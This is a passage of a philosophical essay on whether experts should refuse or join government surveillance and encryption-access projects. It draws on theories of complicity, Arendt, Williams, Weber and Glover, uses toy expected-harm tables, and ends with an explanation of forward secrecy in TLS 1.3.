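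Rogaway admits that people often can't foresee whether a line of work will do good or harm. This is a serious problem for anyone who applies his rule to access. Varia could accept the whole rule and reply that he is trying to limit surveillance. Rogaway also doubts that many scientists follow the rule. He recalls a job candidate at his university, a data-mining researcher with military funding, who told him earnestly that she was "a body without a soul".

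Still, with his programme, refusers can answer the complaint that they leave the public with nothing. A researcher who declines access work and instead builds a messaging system harder to monitor has used the time as Cohn hoped.

### Answerable for what others do

The arguments so far rest mainly on consequences, but a critic may also refuse because helping would make her complicit in the harm she expects the system to cause. This differs from the worry about integrity that Bernard Williams raises in his story of George, a chemist offered a job in weapons research. Integrity concerns a person's own deepest commitments.

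Complicity is puzzling on large projects because most people's work makes little difference to the outcome. If one engineer out of 500 resigns, the agency hires another and the system is still finished on time. If people are accountable only for harms they made a difference to, or only for harms they could control, then each of the 500 can deny responsibility, and nobody is accountable for what they built together.

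*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) describes the central principle of the philosopher Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000). People who intentionally take part in a wrong that others do are accountable for what the group does together, however much or little difference their own part makes. They take part by acting with what Kutz calls a participatory intention, which means doing their own share in order to bring about a shared result. In his example, one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese. Neither purchase amounts to a picnic, but each friend made it so that they could have one, so each can say "we did it". On Kutz's view, people who contribute to a collective wrong with the same kind of intention must also acknowledge it as something they did together.

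Kutz expects people to deny that they are taking part in the larger project their work serves. He imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. He also imagines Miriam, a pacifist in a university laboratory, who develops technology that the Defense Department pays for and will probably use in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she can't leave the project out when she describes what she is doing.

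Pauer-Studer thinks this reply leans too heavily on psychology. Kutz says Miriam could not sustain the excuse in her own mind, but some people deceive themselves well enough that they could sustain it indefinitely. Pauer-Studer would ask whether a person's account of her job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution she works for.

Other philosophers doubt that anyone can be complicit without affecting anything. The Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner, who debated Kutz on the subject in 2005, held that people take part in the wrongs of others only by contributing causally to them. Bazargan-Forward (2017) argues in *Complicity* that causation can account for the standard cases of complicity, but leaves room for a kind that it can't explain. Kutz still holds some people more responsible than others. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a commentary on Kutz's book,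 he treats complicity as an addition to the responsibility that people bear for harm they cause directly.

Kutz's account fits employees better than independent researchers, because an engineer on an agency's payroll has joined the agency's project. An academic who publishes an access design on her own initiative has not joined anyone's project, and she may hope that no government ever uses the design.

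### How much blame, and for what

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) give an account of complicity that can include the academic. They draw on experience of emergency medicine in conflict zones, where aid workers may have to supply a warlord to reach starving people. They define complicity as a causal contribution, or a potential one, to somebody else's wrong. A helper can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's aims or acting jointly with him. It is enough that she knew, or could and should have known, that she might be contributing to something wrong.

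*On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of the book by its own writers, limits what counts as complicity. People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, and each is fully responsible for it. Someone whose conduct could not affect the wrong, such as a person who pardons it after it is entirely over, is not complicit, though she may deserve blame for other reasons.

The blame that a complicit person deserves depends on four factors:

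- How bad the wrong is. Lepora and Goodin mean the act itself, which they separate from the blameworthiness of whoever commits it.
- How responsible the helper is. She must have acted voluntarily, and known (or been in a position where she should have known) that she was contributing and that the act was wrong.
- How much she contributed, and in what way. A contribution counts for more if the wrong could not have happened without it, if it came late in the chain of events, or if it is hard to reverse. It also matters whether she helped to make the plan or only followed it.
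- How far she shares the wrongdoer's purposes.

An online guide, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for combining these:

blameworthiness = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility appears in both halves of the formula, so a person who has none deserves no blame. A bank clerk who opens the vault at gunpoint has contributed to the robbery but isn't to blame for it. Shared purpose appears only in the second half, so a helper who hates the project can still deserve blame for what she contributed. Because the second half leaves out badness, the formula, taken literally, adds as much blame for wanting a trivial wrong as for wanting a terrible one, unless the score for purpose already reflects the difference. Badness also has no unit of measurement, and the formula is more useful for keeping track of the considerations than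 for calculating an answer.

It also gives only pro tanto blame, which is blame for this one contribution before anyone weighs the good it did. Lepora and Goodin think that contributing to a wrong can be right if there is no other way to achieve a greater good. The aid worker may be right to supply the warlord, but they want her to admit that she is contributing to something wrong. So a critic who shows that helping would make her complicit has a reason to refuse, but other reasons might outweigh it.

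### The audit log and the search function

Suppose an agency is building a system to search the private messages of a whole population, and two of its engineers oppose the system. One writes the search function, and the other writes the audit log, which records which official searched for whom and when.

Both contribute to the same wrong. Both took the job freely and know what the system is for, and neither shares the agency's purposes. But officials use the search function every time they look into someone's messages, and could not search on that scale without it, whereas the system would run perfectly well without a log. With invented scores between 0 and 1, the formula gives:

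| Factor | Search function | Audit log |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Shared purpose | 0 | 0 |
| Blameworthiness | 0.56 | 0.08 |

On these figures, the engineer who writes the search function is seven times as blameworthy. If she came to share some of the agency's purposes (a score of 0.5), her total would rise to 1.06.

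The log's low score depends on politics as well as engineering. If parliament would never approve the system without a log, the log helps bring the system into existence. Raising its contribution to 0.6 gives a score of 0.48, close to that of the search function. The engineer may not know whether parliament would insist on a log, but the responsibility factor covers what she could and should have found out, so she ought to follow the parliamentary debate before she accepts the job.

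A log may also prevent some wrongful searches, and the formula does not separately count harm prevented. Luban (2021) discusses this problem in a far graver case in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*. Bernhard Lösener, a lawyer in the Nazi interior ministry, helped draft the Nuremberg Laws and fought for clauses that reduced the number of people who would be persecuted under them. Luban applies Lepora and Goodin's four factors and concludes that Lösener contributed both to the persecution and to limiting it, and that these contributions do not cancel each other out. The engineer's position has the same structure if her log deters some abuses and also helps the system get through parliament.

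How much the log protects people depends on who reads it. An independent inspector who can punish misuse might deter many officials. If only the agency reads it, the log may do little except help the agency reassure the public. The log also lists everyone the agency has investigated, which makes it worth stealing. Abelson and colleagues report that Chinese agents hacked into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably for counterintelligence.

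Kutz would probably hold both engineers accountable for the searches. "I only wrote the log" resembles Miriam's excuse, since a log of searches makes no sense without the searches. As Luban notes, Kutz does accept that different circumstances call for different responses, including when a participant would prefer parts of the project to fail. Pauer-Studer's proposed test is more helpful to the engineer who wrote the log. She can coherently describe her job as protecting the public if the agency's rules oblige somebody to act on what the log shows. Otherwise, that description is hard to defend.

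All these accounts assume that the system does wrong, so they can't show that access is wrong. They can explain why a critic who is already sure of this feels bound to refuse, and how much blame she would take on by helping. But a researcher like Varia, who hopes for a system that society could justly accept, may deny that there would be any wrong to be complicit in.

### Arendt on the lesser evil

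The engineer who writes the log may think of her work as the lesser evil. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt distrusted that defence in her essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964, republished 2023). She had heard it from German officials who stayed in their posts under Hitler. They said afterwards that they had prevented worse things, and that those who withdrew had thought only of saving their own souls.

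Arendt answered that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". She thought the Nazi government had deliberately exploited this. It introduced its measures against the Jews gradually, and people accepted each one on the grounds that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. Officials who reason this way compare each new measure only with the worse one they fear, and forget how much they have already accepted.

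She also rejected the excuse that officials had merely obeyed. In her view, an adult who obeys a government supports it, and no leader can accomplish anything without the help of others. If enough people refused positions of responsibility, even without rebelling, the government would be in serious trouble. But she thought that those who withdrew under Hitler had asked themselves whether they could go on living with themselves if they took part, and had not withdrawn to bring him down.

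Arendt was writing about a regime, not an ordinary project, and she says that most of her argument applies to totalitarianism. Every public job in Nazi Germany, even sports journalism, required people to accept the regime's principles, so only those who left public life altogether could avoid being implicated in its crimes. An engineer in a democracy can usually turn down one project and keep her profession, and she can also criticise the project in the press or support a legal challenge. People also disagree in good faith about whether police access with a warrant is an evil. Arendt's essay therefore doesn't show that a cryptographer who advises a government committee is on the way to moral collapse.

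Her claim about forgetting could still be true of an ordinary office. Luban quotes James Thomson, one of the first American officials to resign in protest over the Vietnam War, on what he called the "effectiveness trap". Officials keep quiet about today's decision so that they will have influence over a more important one later, and they may go on doing this indefinitely. The engineer could fall into the same trap by letting the agency keep the log for one year instead of five, because she is saving her objections for something bigger.

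Luban tested Arendt's argument on two lawyers who stayed in their posts under Hitler. One was Lösener, a Nazi by conviction who said he had always opposed persecution. The other was Helmuth James von Moltke, an opponent of the Nazis who used a legal post in military intelligence to argue against war crimes. Luban finds that neither man lost his principles, and concludes that Arendt's position is too simple. He chose them because both could claim to have reduced the harm, and he doesn't present them as typical. Their cases suggest that forgetting isn't inevitable, but they can't show how often other people forget.

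Luban suspects that both men held firm because they kept resisting. People who speak up have to rehearse their reasons, and they find it more embarrassing to back down later. They also need allies, or at least silent sympathisers. An official who has neither can't reduce the harm, and Luban agrees with Arendt that such a person should leave.

Someone who stays can make the forgetting easier to notice by writing down in advance what she will not accept. Lendl did this by publishing his limits soon after joining the European group. If he ever supports a scheme that breaks them, his readers can ask what changed.

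## Is refusal only a wish for clean hands?

According to the moral-purity objection, critics who refuse to work on a dangerous system are thinking only of their own souls. The German officials whom Hannah Arendt criticised had obvious reasons to make this charge against those who withdrew, but people with nothing to excuse make it too. In the objection's strongest form, the refuser knows that she won't stop the system. Somebody with less skill or fewer scruples will build it, and it will do more harm than it would have done with her help. Her refusal keeps her conscience clean but leaves the people who have to live with the system worse off.

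The objection claims that refusing leaves people worse off and that the refuser cares more about her own innocence than about them. People who make it often treat the first claim as proof of the second, but someone can refuse out of real concern for the people affected and still misjudge the results. A refuser can also be right that a project will do harm even if she is vain.

### A dispute over military money

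In a recent online exchange, commenters debated whether researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) should take money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. One opposed the funding and wanted developers to give AI firm moral principles instead, such as peace and lawful behaviour. Another made the objection bluntly, replying that this substituted moral purity for thinking about cause and effect. The Department of War, as the US government now calls its defence department, would build AI systems with or without these researchers, the second commenter argued. If they refused, it would rely on whoever was left, and its systems would be less well aligned. The refusers would have brought about what they feared just to feel that they had "clean hands". The commenter thought all that mattered was whether the research, if it succeeded, would make a catastrophe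 less likely.

The commenter granted that the objector was morally serious, and gave no evidence about motive beyond the objector's conclusion. The claim about results is more substantial, but the commenter's question doesn't settle it, because researchers would also need to know how likely the work is to succeed and what the department would do with it. The commenter says the department has the budget and the incentive to solve alignment, because it can't deploy systems that behave unpredictably. Someone who fears those deployments could cite the same incentive as a reason to refuse the money.

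### Weber's two ethics

The commenter and the objector disagree partly about what people have to answer for. In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture published in 1919, Max Weber distinguishes an ethic of conviction from an ethic of responsibility. A person who follows the ethic of conviction does what is right and leaves the results to God, while one who follows the ethic of responsibility must answer for the results she could foresee.

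Weber, a German sociologist, gives the example of a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. He is unmoved even if others show him that his action will strengthen his opponents and deepen the oppression of his own class. If a well-meant action ends badly, he blames the world or other people's stupidity. He feels responsible only for keeping the flame of protest alight. Followers of the ethic of responsibility, by contrast, allow for people's ordinary failings because they think they have no right to assume that others will be good.

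Weber's argument seems to favour engagement, but it is just as demanding for people who help. Suppose a cryptographer builds a waiting period into an access mechanism and assumes that no later government will remove it. She is relying on other people's goodness, which Weber says she may not do. If a government does remove it, she can't simply blame the politicians.

A refuser can also follow the ethic of responsibility. Much of Cindy Cohn's case against access work is a forecast of what thieves, foreign governments and legislators will do. Even if that forecast is wrong, she has taken the consequences into account.

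Weber concluded that the ethics of responsibility and the ethics of conviction supplement each other. He thought that no ethical system could determine when a good end justifies dangerous means. He suspected that nine out of ten of the conviction politicians then appearing in Germany were windbags, drunk on romantic feelings. But he was moved when a mature person who truly felt responsible for the consequences reached a point where he had to say, "Here I stand; I can do no other." On Weber's view, a refusal deserves respect if the refuser has first faced the harm it may do to other people. He gave no rule for when the refuser may stop weighing consequences, so two conscientious people could stop at different points.

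### George the chemist

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of a refusal that seems to make things worse. He presented it in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defended utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. It was Williams's main target, but he thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory to capture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006).

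George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His poor health limits the work he could do. His wife has to work to support the family, and they have great trouble finding care for their small children. The strain is harming all of them, especially the children.

An older chemist offers to get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to a man his age who has no such scruples and will probably pursue it with more zeal. The older chemist admits that he is making the offer partly because the other candidate alarms him. George's wife, whom he loves deeply, sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

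Williams thinks a utilitarian would have to say that George should take the job, and would have to find the answer obvious. George's family would be better off, and the weapons research would go more slowly.

Unlike a critic who joins a project to make it safer, George is offered no chance to make the weapons less dangerous. Apart from helping his family, he would do good only by working less eagerly than his rival, so he would be paid for research that he hoped would go slowly. By contrast, a cryptographer who thinks that police should be able to open only one phone at a time could work on that limit wholeheartedly.

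### What Williams says about integrity

Williams gives a second case alongside George's. Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, finds soldiers about to shoot 20 captives as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim the privilege of shooting one of the captives. If Jim accepts, the other 19 will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all 20. The captives beg him to accept.

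Consequentialists hold people as responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams calls this negative responsibility, and he objects that it neglects the role of other people's intentions. If Jim refuses, Pedro will kill the captives, but Jim will not have made him do it. On this view, George would have to decide what to do with his working life based on his rival's eagerness. A utilitarian's decisions could depend without limit on other people's harmful plans.

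Williams then argues that happiness can't be everyone's only aim, because people become happy by caring about other things. People build their lives around some of these concerns, which he calls commitments. One of his examples is abolishing chemical and biological warfare. He thinks it absurd to ask someone to set aside such a commitment whenever other people's plans tip the utilitarian calculation against it. Williams describes this as an attack on the person's integrity, because his actions would no longer come from his own convictions.

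He thinks the utilitarian is wrong about George but probably right about Jim, so he does not claim that integrity outweighs any amount of harm. He says that his remarks about integrity don't solve such dilemmas by themselves. His argument also doesn't rely on how bad George or Jim would feel. Anyone who counts those feelings as one more harm to weigh has already adopted the utilitarian's point of view, from which Jim's distress is trivial beside the captives' lives. He admits that invented cases can arbitrarily restrict the choices, and that people might object to George's case in particular for this reason. A real George might find other work or campaign against the laboratory.

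Williams leaves open why the two cases differ, but he suggests asking how far an objection to killing people is really an objection to their being killed. A critic of surveillance can ask a similar question. If she mainly objects to police watching innocent people, she has reason to care how many they watch, whoever designs the system. Her own commitment might then lead her to help, as Mayank Varia's seems to have done. If she mainly objects to turning her skills against the people those skills should protect, a narrower design won't remove her objection.

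He also asks how much it matters that the people at risk are real and present, as they are for Jim, rather than hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else. Most of the people an access system might harm are distant and unidentified. This may help explain why turning down work on such a system is easier than refusing Jim's captives, but harm is no less serious for a person who is far away or unidentified.

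One of Williams's observations helps the other side. George's wife has some reason to care about his integrity, but the captives have no interest in Jim's, and Williams thinks this is quite proper. People whose messages the police may read are more like the captives. If a refuser tells them that she kept her integrity, she explains her choice but gives them no reason to be glad of it.

### When a refusal is self-indulgent

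In a later paper, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams takes up the charge that people who refuse only want to keep their hands clean. He calls this the charge of moral self-indulgence, meaning a concern for one's own purity at other people's expense. He considers the hardest cases for a refuser, in which refusing will, beyond reasonable doubt, lead to a worse result.

If "self-indulgent" only meant "choosing a worse result for moral reasons", a utilitarian who used the word would just be repeating that he disagrees. To add anything, he has to identify a fault that other people would recognise too. Williams finds one in the person who thinks about her own generosity, and takes pleasure in having expressed it, instead of thinking about what somebody needs. He compares a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who acts to keep up his image of himself as a great Tristan.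 He thinks self-indulgent people also end up acting differently, because their concern has shifted from others to themselves.

The charge of wanting only clean hands fits a cryptographer who refuses mainly so that she can see herself as someone who never helped the police. It doesn't fit one who refuses because she fears that foreign police will use an access mechanism to trace dissidents, since she is thinking about the dissidents, even if her forecast is wrong.

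Some people who refuse say that if the evil must happen, it will not happen through them. Williams argues that these words, though they sound self-regarding, don't express a particular motive. The speaker may be afraid of being tainted, which Williams accepts can invite a charge of cowardice. She may also be refusing to do something she objects to for other reasons.

He similarly says that people with integrity act from what they care about most, and that integrity isn't a further motive. Someone who refuses in order to preserve her integrity has therefore begun to think about herself, and she would do better to say what is wrong with the work.

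Williams says it isn't at all easy to tell whether self-indulgence is the motive, in other people or in oneself. He treats a person's sacrifice as some evidence against it, but he notes that people can make sacrifices while admiring their own virtue. A critic who accuses a colleague of wanting clean hands is therefore usually guessing.

Even if Williams is right, he has answered only the claim about motive. Someone who refuses only out of concern for the dissidents can still leave them with a worse system.

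### Protest without hope of success

A refuser may also announce her decision in public without expecting to change anything. The American philosopher Thomas Hill defends such gestures in *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (1991), an article first published in 1979. He takes seriously the suspicion that these protesters only want to be, or to appear, morally pure.

Hill accepts that people often have good reason to stay quietly in a partly corrupt institution so that they can reform it. But if they can stay only by doing wrong themselves, for example by spreading false rumours or misusing funds, he thinks they have to leave, either quietly or in protest. He imagines a car worker whose factory has switched to making tanks for an unjust war. The factory can easily replace him, and the worker believes nobody would listen to his protest. Hill thinks the worker would be complicit if he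 kept building tanks, but this alone doesn't show whether he should protest or just resign.

Hill rejects two reasons for protesting. The first is that protesting would make the worker feel better, which may be a good reason for him to do it but doesn't make it admirable. The second is that a protest punishes the wrongdoers a little, but the worst offenders are the least likely to care what a moralist thinks of them.

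Hill prefers the idea that a protester dissociates herself from the wrong. In his view, what a person is morally depends partly on the people and causes she associates herself with, as well as on what she contributes to them. She can associate herself with an injustice just by condoning it, even if she commits none herself. She can dissociate herself by denouncing it and siding openly with the victims, which Hill thinks can be commendable even if it doesn't stop anything.

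He thinks the gesture is more or less commendable depending on how serious the wrong is, whether there is any hope of reform, how closely the person was involved before, how much good she could do by staying, and what else motivates her. He also thinks it would be foolish and dangerous to refuse all dealings with corrupt groups, and self-righteous to keep proclaiming that one isn't a member.

Hill's argument most strongly supports people whom the public already associates with a project, such as an adviser whose favourable report a company has published. A cryptographer who has never worked on access has much less to dissociate herself from. Because Hill also counts the good a person could do by staying, his argument allows someone like Otmar Lendl to take part. Lendl joined the European expert group hoping to limit the damage.

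*Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (Blog of the APA, 2025) defends resistance without hope, using the example of Jewish ghetto residents who fought the Nazis. It argues that the threat of extermination was so great a wrong that it required a response even if nobody could avert it, and that ordinary protest would not have been enough. Few people would call those fighters self-indulgent, but they were resisting their own murder, whereas the moral-purity objection concerns people who might have protected others by taking part. The example shows that hopeless resistance can be right, but not that experts may refuse to help when their help would reduce harm to others.

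### What consequentialists reply

Tena Thau, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that avoiding complicity has any value apart from its results. In LSE's *What's the Point of Protest* (2023), she responds to Jonathan Parry's argument that people should object when a government claims to be pursuing an unjust policy for their sake. Parry thought that objecting preserved their integrity even if it changed nothing, and compared it to joining a boycott.

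Thau agrees that unsuccessful protests can be worthwhile, because they might have worked, and they can add to a larger movement, show solidarity or start a debate. But she thinks the best reason to join a boycott is that boycotts work. In her view, if people knew beforehand that a boycott had no chance of making a difference, joining it might feel good but would have no moral significance. In 2003, 1.5 million people marched in London against the invasion of Iraq. The movement faded while the war killed more than 300,000 people, and Thau says the protesters' integrity means nothing next to those deaths.

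She also fears that people who feel innocent will stop trying to end the harm. Fossil-fuel companies have spent heavily on advertising that encourages people to change their own lifestyles, which draws attention away from the companies. Her warning applies to a cryptographer who turns down access work and then forgets about it, but not to one who uses the time to expose flaws in access schemes or build better private messaging.

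Consequentialists can also question Williams's account of George. If George wants fewer chemical weapons in the world, he seems to serve that commitment by taking the job from his keener rival. His integrity is at risk only if he is committed to staying out of the work himself, and this looks like the self-concern that Williams says needn't be involved. Williams's defenders can answer that a commitment also governs how people pursue it. A man who values friendship doesn't betray his friend to stop two strangers from betraying theirs, and nobody thinks this shows he cares only about himself. This is a good answer to the charge of self-concern, but it leaves open how much harm George may allow before he has to take the job.

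Another reply is that the victims have commitments too. If surveillance exposes a journalist's sources, she may lose the work she has built her life around, and it is hard to see why the engineer's commitments should count for more than hers. Sincerity also doesn't make a commitment good. An official may be deeply committed to reading everyone's messages, and making him stop would be no loss.

A more conciliatory consequentialist might want engineers to have strong scruples, because people who have them do more good over a lifetime. He could still say that an engineer acted wrongly on the rare occasion when her scruples led to a worse result. Williams thinks there is great tension in this position. If she reasoned as a good person does, and we want people to be like that, then calling her act "wrong" can't mean that she should have reasoned better or that we should bring people up differently.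 But the consequentialist can accept some of that tension. He can be glad that engineers find weapons work hard to accept and still try to persuade one of them that this job is an exception. He can't also accuse her of a bad motive if she refuses, because her refusal comes from a disposition he wants her to have.

Zheng (2020), in *#NotAllMen and #NotMyPresident*, offers a way to combine the two positions. She argues that distancing oneself from an injustice one's own group upholds matters when people judge individuals, but far less for social change. A refuser may therefore deserve respect even though her refusal does little for the people she meant to help.

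### Which refusals the objection fits

The motive charge fits some reasons for refusing better than others. Even where it fails, there may be other grounds for thinking that the refusal was a mistake:

| Reason for refusing | Does the motive charge fit? | What could still make the refusal a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| She expects the system to do more harm if she helps | No | Her forecast is wrong |
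| She thinks the system wrongs people whatever its results | No | Her help would prevent a much greater wrong |
| She wants to side openly with the people affected | Only if she mainly wants to look good | She could protect them better by taking part |
| She is afraid of being tainted | Often | The people affected bear the cost of her fear |
| She enjoys being known as someone who refused | Yes | She may not have considered the results at all |

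A refuser who wants to check her motive could ask how she would feel if the project collapsed for an unrelated reason, such as a budget cut. If she fears for the people it would have harmed, she should be relieved. If she is disappointed because her refusal no longer stands out, her critics are at least partly right about her motive. She could also ask whether she would refuse if nobody found out, although a yes wouldn't rule out private vanity about her purity.

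The claim about results is harder to dismiss, and it depends on facts such as whether a rival would take the job and whether the critic could have changed the design. A critic who refuses because of a forecast should change her mind if those facts contradict it. One who thinks the work is wrong in itself may still refuse, but she has to admit that other people may be worse off as a result. Even Williams thinks the results probably decide a case as extreme as Jim's.

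### The same charge against those who help

People who take part can be just as concerned with themselves. Williams says that utilitarians can be self-indulgent too, and describes a man who, for the sake of the general welfare, abandons someone who depends on him. The man cares less about other people than about his image of himself as a virtuous utilitarian. An adviser who enjoys being the realist, willing to do what squeamish colleagues won't, has the same fault.

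Engagement also brings ordinary rewards. The older chemist offers George a salary along with the argument about the rival, and a researcher who accepts a military grant gets a budget as well as a chance to make AI safer. Needing the money isn't shameful, but George's pay doesn't help the people the weapons might kill, so he shouldn't count it as part of the good he does for them.

The work may also be attractive in itself. Exceptional access is a difficult, unsolved problem, and a researcher who finds it fascinating has a motive to believe that working on it is her duty. She may be right, but she would probably have wanted to work on it anyway.

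Status is harder to notice than money. Weber called vanity a sort of occupational disease among scholars, but a relatively harmless one, because it doesn't usually disturb their research. He thought it far more dangerous in politicians, because it tempts them to seek the glamorous appearance of power instead of power itself. A cryptographer who joins a government committee moves from scholarship towards politics. She may come to value the briefings and the minister's attention without checking whether her advice has changed the design.

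People who refuse to work on a project that pays well often give something up, so their motives may be less open to suspicion than those of people who join. But people can also gain status by refusing if their colleagues admire it. Most cryptographers oppose exceptional access, so Varia and Stefan Savage probably risked more of their colleagues' goodwill by presenting designs in Santa Barbara than they would have by staying silent.

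## Would someone else build it anyway?

People who accept work they disapprove of often say that somebody else would do it if they refused, as the older chemist told George. The excuse relies on a substitute building the same system just as quickly, in which case refusing seems to protect nobody.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else would do it anyway in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He concludes that the excuse is sometimes sound but often leaves out consequences that matter.

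### Glover on making no difference

Glover begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country would do better not to develop them, but says, correctly, that another scientist will take the job if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer or the chief torturer of the South African police could say the same. Few people would accept the excuse from a torturer, but people who judge actions by their results, as Glover does, can't easily say what is wrong with it.

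Glover separates the argument that someone else would do it anyway from the claim that one person's share is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's plate of 100 beans. The bandits later have moral doubts, so on the next raid each takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

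This answers an engineer who says that she wrote only a few lines of a harmful program, but not one who says that a colleague would have written the same lines. If one bandit stays at home and a recruit takes the beans he would have taken, the villagers lose just as much.

Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help much either. Glover cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question has to include everything that affects the results. For the weapons scientist, the question becomes what would happen if every scientist accepted such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. Again, the weapons would get built either way.

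Glover's better reply is that the scientist's choice has side effects. If he turned the job down, he could look for more useful research. His rivals probably don't choose their work for its social value, so less is lost if one of them goes to the weapons laboratory instead. Colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research if he joins it. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly change what other scientists think acceptable, and he can campaign against the laboratory without looking like a hypocrite, whereas a rival who fails to get the job will probably just complain about the shortage of jobs.

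Taking the job could also change the scientist. If he plans to slow the research by working as little as he can without getting fired, he has to deceive his employer every day. Glover doubts that people can confine a habit of deception to one part of their lives. The scientist might also be so disgusted by his work that he loses the self-respect he needs to behave well elsewhere.

These effects don't always outweigh the case for accepting. Glover imagines an obscure scientist who, like George, has a family to support and little chance of other work. Nobody would notice his refusal, and he has no better research to turn to.

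Some side effects grow because people copy one another. Glover calls these spirals. In his example, some people stop buying a currency, so others trust it less and stop buying it too. A refusal could start a spiral if it encouraged others to refuse, but he admits nobody can say in advance how many refusals it would take. He still thinks that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

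He is less sympathetic to appeals to fairness. If one of eight people pushing a car stops, the others have to push harder, which is unfair to them. But someone who doesn't vote doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, replies that people who care about fairness think it's wrong not to do your part even if nobody else has to do more. A cryptographer who accepts a job that her colleagues are boycotting is more like the person who stops pushing, because she makes the boycott harder to sustain.

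A refuser may claim that the evil will not happen through her. Glover calls this the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian novelist. Glover rejects it where following it would leave other people worse off, and thinks it attracts people partly because they confuse judging a decision with judging a person.

Another reason to be wary of the excuse is its convenience. Glover considers the objection that most people don't reason carefully and tend to favour themselves, so it would be disastrous if they all felt free to use it. He replies that people can learn to look for side effects, and that a moral view could be correct even if it were better not to publicise it. His reply may successfully defend the theory, but a person who wants the job still has good reason to check her reasoning with someone who doesn't stand to gain.

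### If nobody takes the place

Whether the critic can be replaced matters, as does what happens to the project if no one replaces her.

Suppose a government offers a critic a job designing an access system. The system will do 60 units of harm if she designs it and 80 if a replacement does. The government has a 0.8 probability of finding a replacement. If it can't find one, it may build a crude system that does 100 units of harm. If it would, the expected harm if she refuses is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 100 = 84 units, so her help reduces expected harm by 24 units.

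But an empty place may stop the project instead. The expected harm if she refuses is then 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 0 = 64, and her help prevents only 4 units. Other probabilities give these results:

| Probability of finding a replacement | Harm her help prevents if an empty place means a crude system | Harm her help prevents if an empty place stops the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 4 |
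| 0.75 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30 | −20 |

Being hard to replace strengthens a critic's case for helping if the government will build something regardless, but it is a reason to refuse if the project would stop without a designer. If the probability that the government will build something regardless is below 0.75, she does more harm than good by helping, because she makes the system more likely to exist. So the fact that nobody else could do the job as well is not enough reason for an expert to take it.

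The other effects of refusing can change the answer. Suppose that if she refused, she would write private messaging software that prevented 10 units of harm. She should still help if the alternative is a crude system, because helping would then prevent 24 units, but she should refuse if her refusal would stop the project. If she doesn't know which would happen, then with these figures she should refuse once she thinks there is more than a 70% chance that the project would stop.

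Her refusal might also persuade other candidates to refuse. If it cut the probability of finding a replacement from 0.8 to 0.7, the expected harm in the case where the project can stop would fall from 64 to 56, which is less than the 60 she would cause by helping. But if the government would rather build a bad system than none, persuading others to refuse would raise the expected harm from 84 to 86.

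All these figures depend on the assumptions that the critic can improve the design, that the improvement doesn't itself make the government more likely to deploy it, and that her replacement would do worse. These assumptions can be compared with what happened in a dispute over internet encryption that began in 2016, in which an organisation refused the work and others took it up.

### Keys that a server throws away

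The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol encrypts the connection between a browser and a website whose address begins with "https". Companies also use it inside their data centres, where one server passes a customer's request to another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that develops internet standards, was preparing a new version, TLS 1.3. The dispute was about how the two computers in a connection agree on a secret key.

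In an older method called RSA key exchange, the browser chose a secret and sent it encrypted under the server's public key. The server decrypted it with a private key that it might keep for years. Anyone who recorded the traffic and later obtained the private key could decrypt all of it. Some companies relied on this and gave their monitoring devices copies of their own servers' private keys.

TLS 1.3 dropped this method and relied mainly on another called Diffie-Hellman. In an example with very small numbers, both computers know two public numbers, 5 and 23. The browser picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The server picks 15, does the same and sends 19. The browser then raises 19 to the power of 6, while the server raises 8 to the power of 15. Both divide by 23 and get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper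 sees only 8 and 19. She could work out the secret by trial and error here, but not with the enormous numbers real systems use.

If the server destroys its 15 after the connection and picks a new number next time, a thief who breaks in later can't use the 15 to recover the 2. Engineers call such single-use numbers ephemeral keys. TLS 1.3 uses them to provide forward secrecy, the protection for past messages that Abelson and colleagues feared police access would remove.

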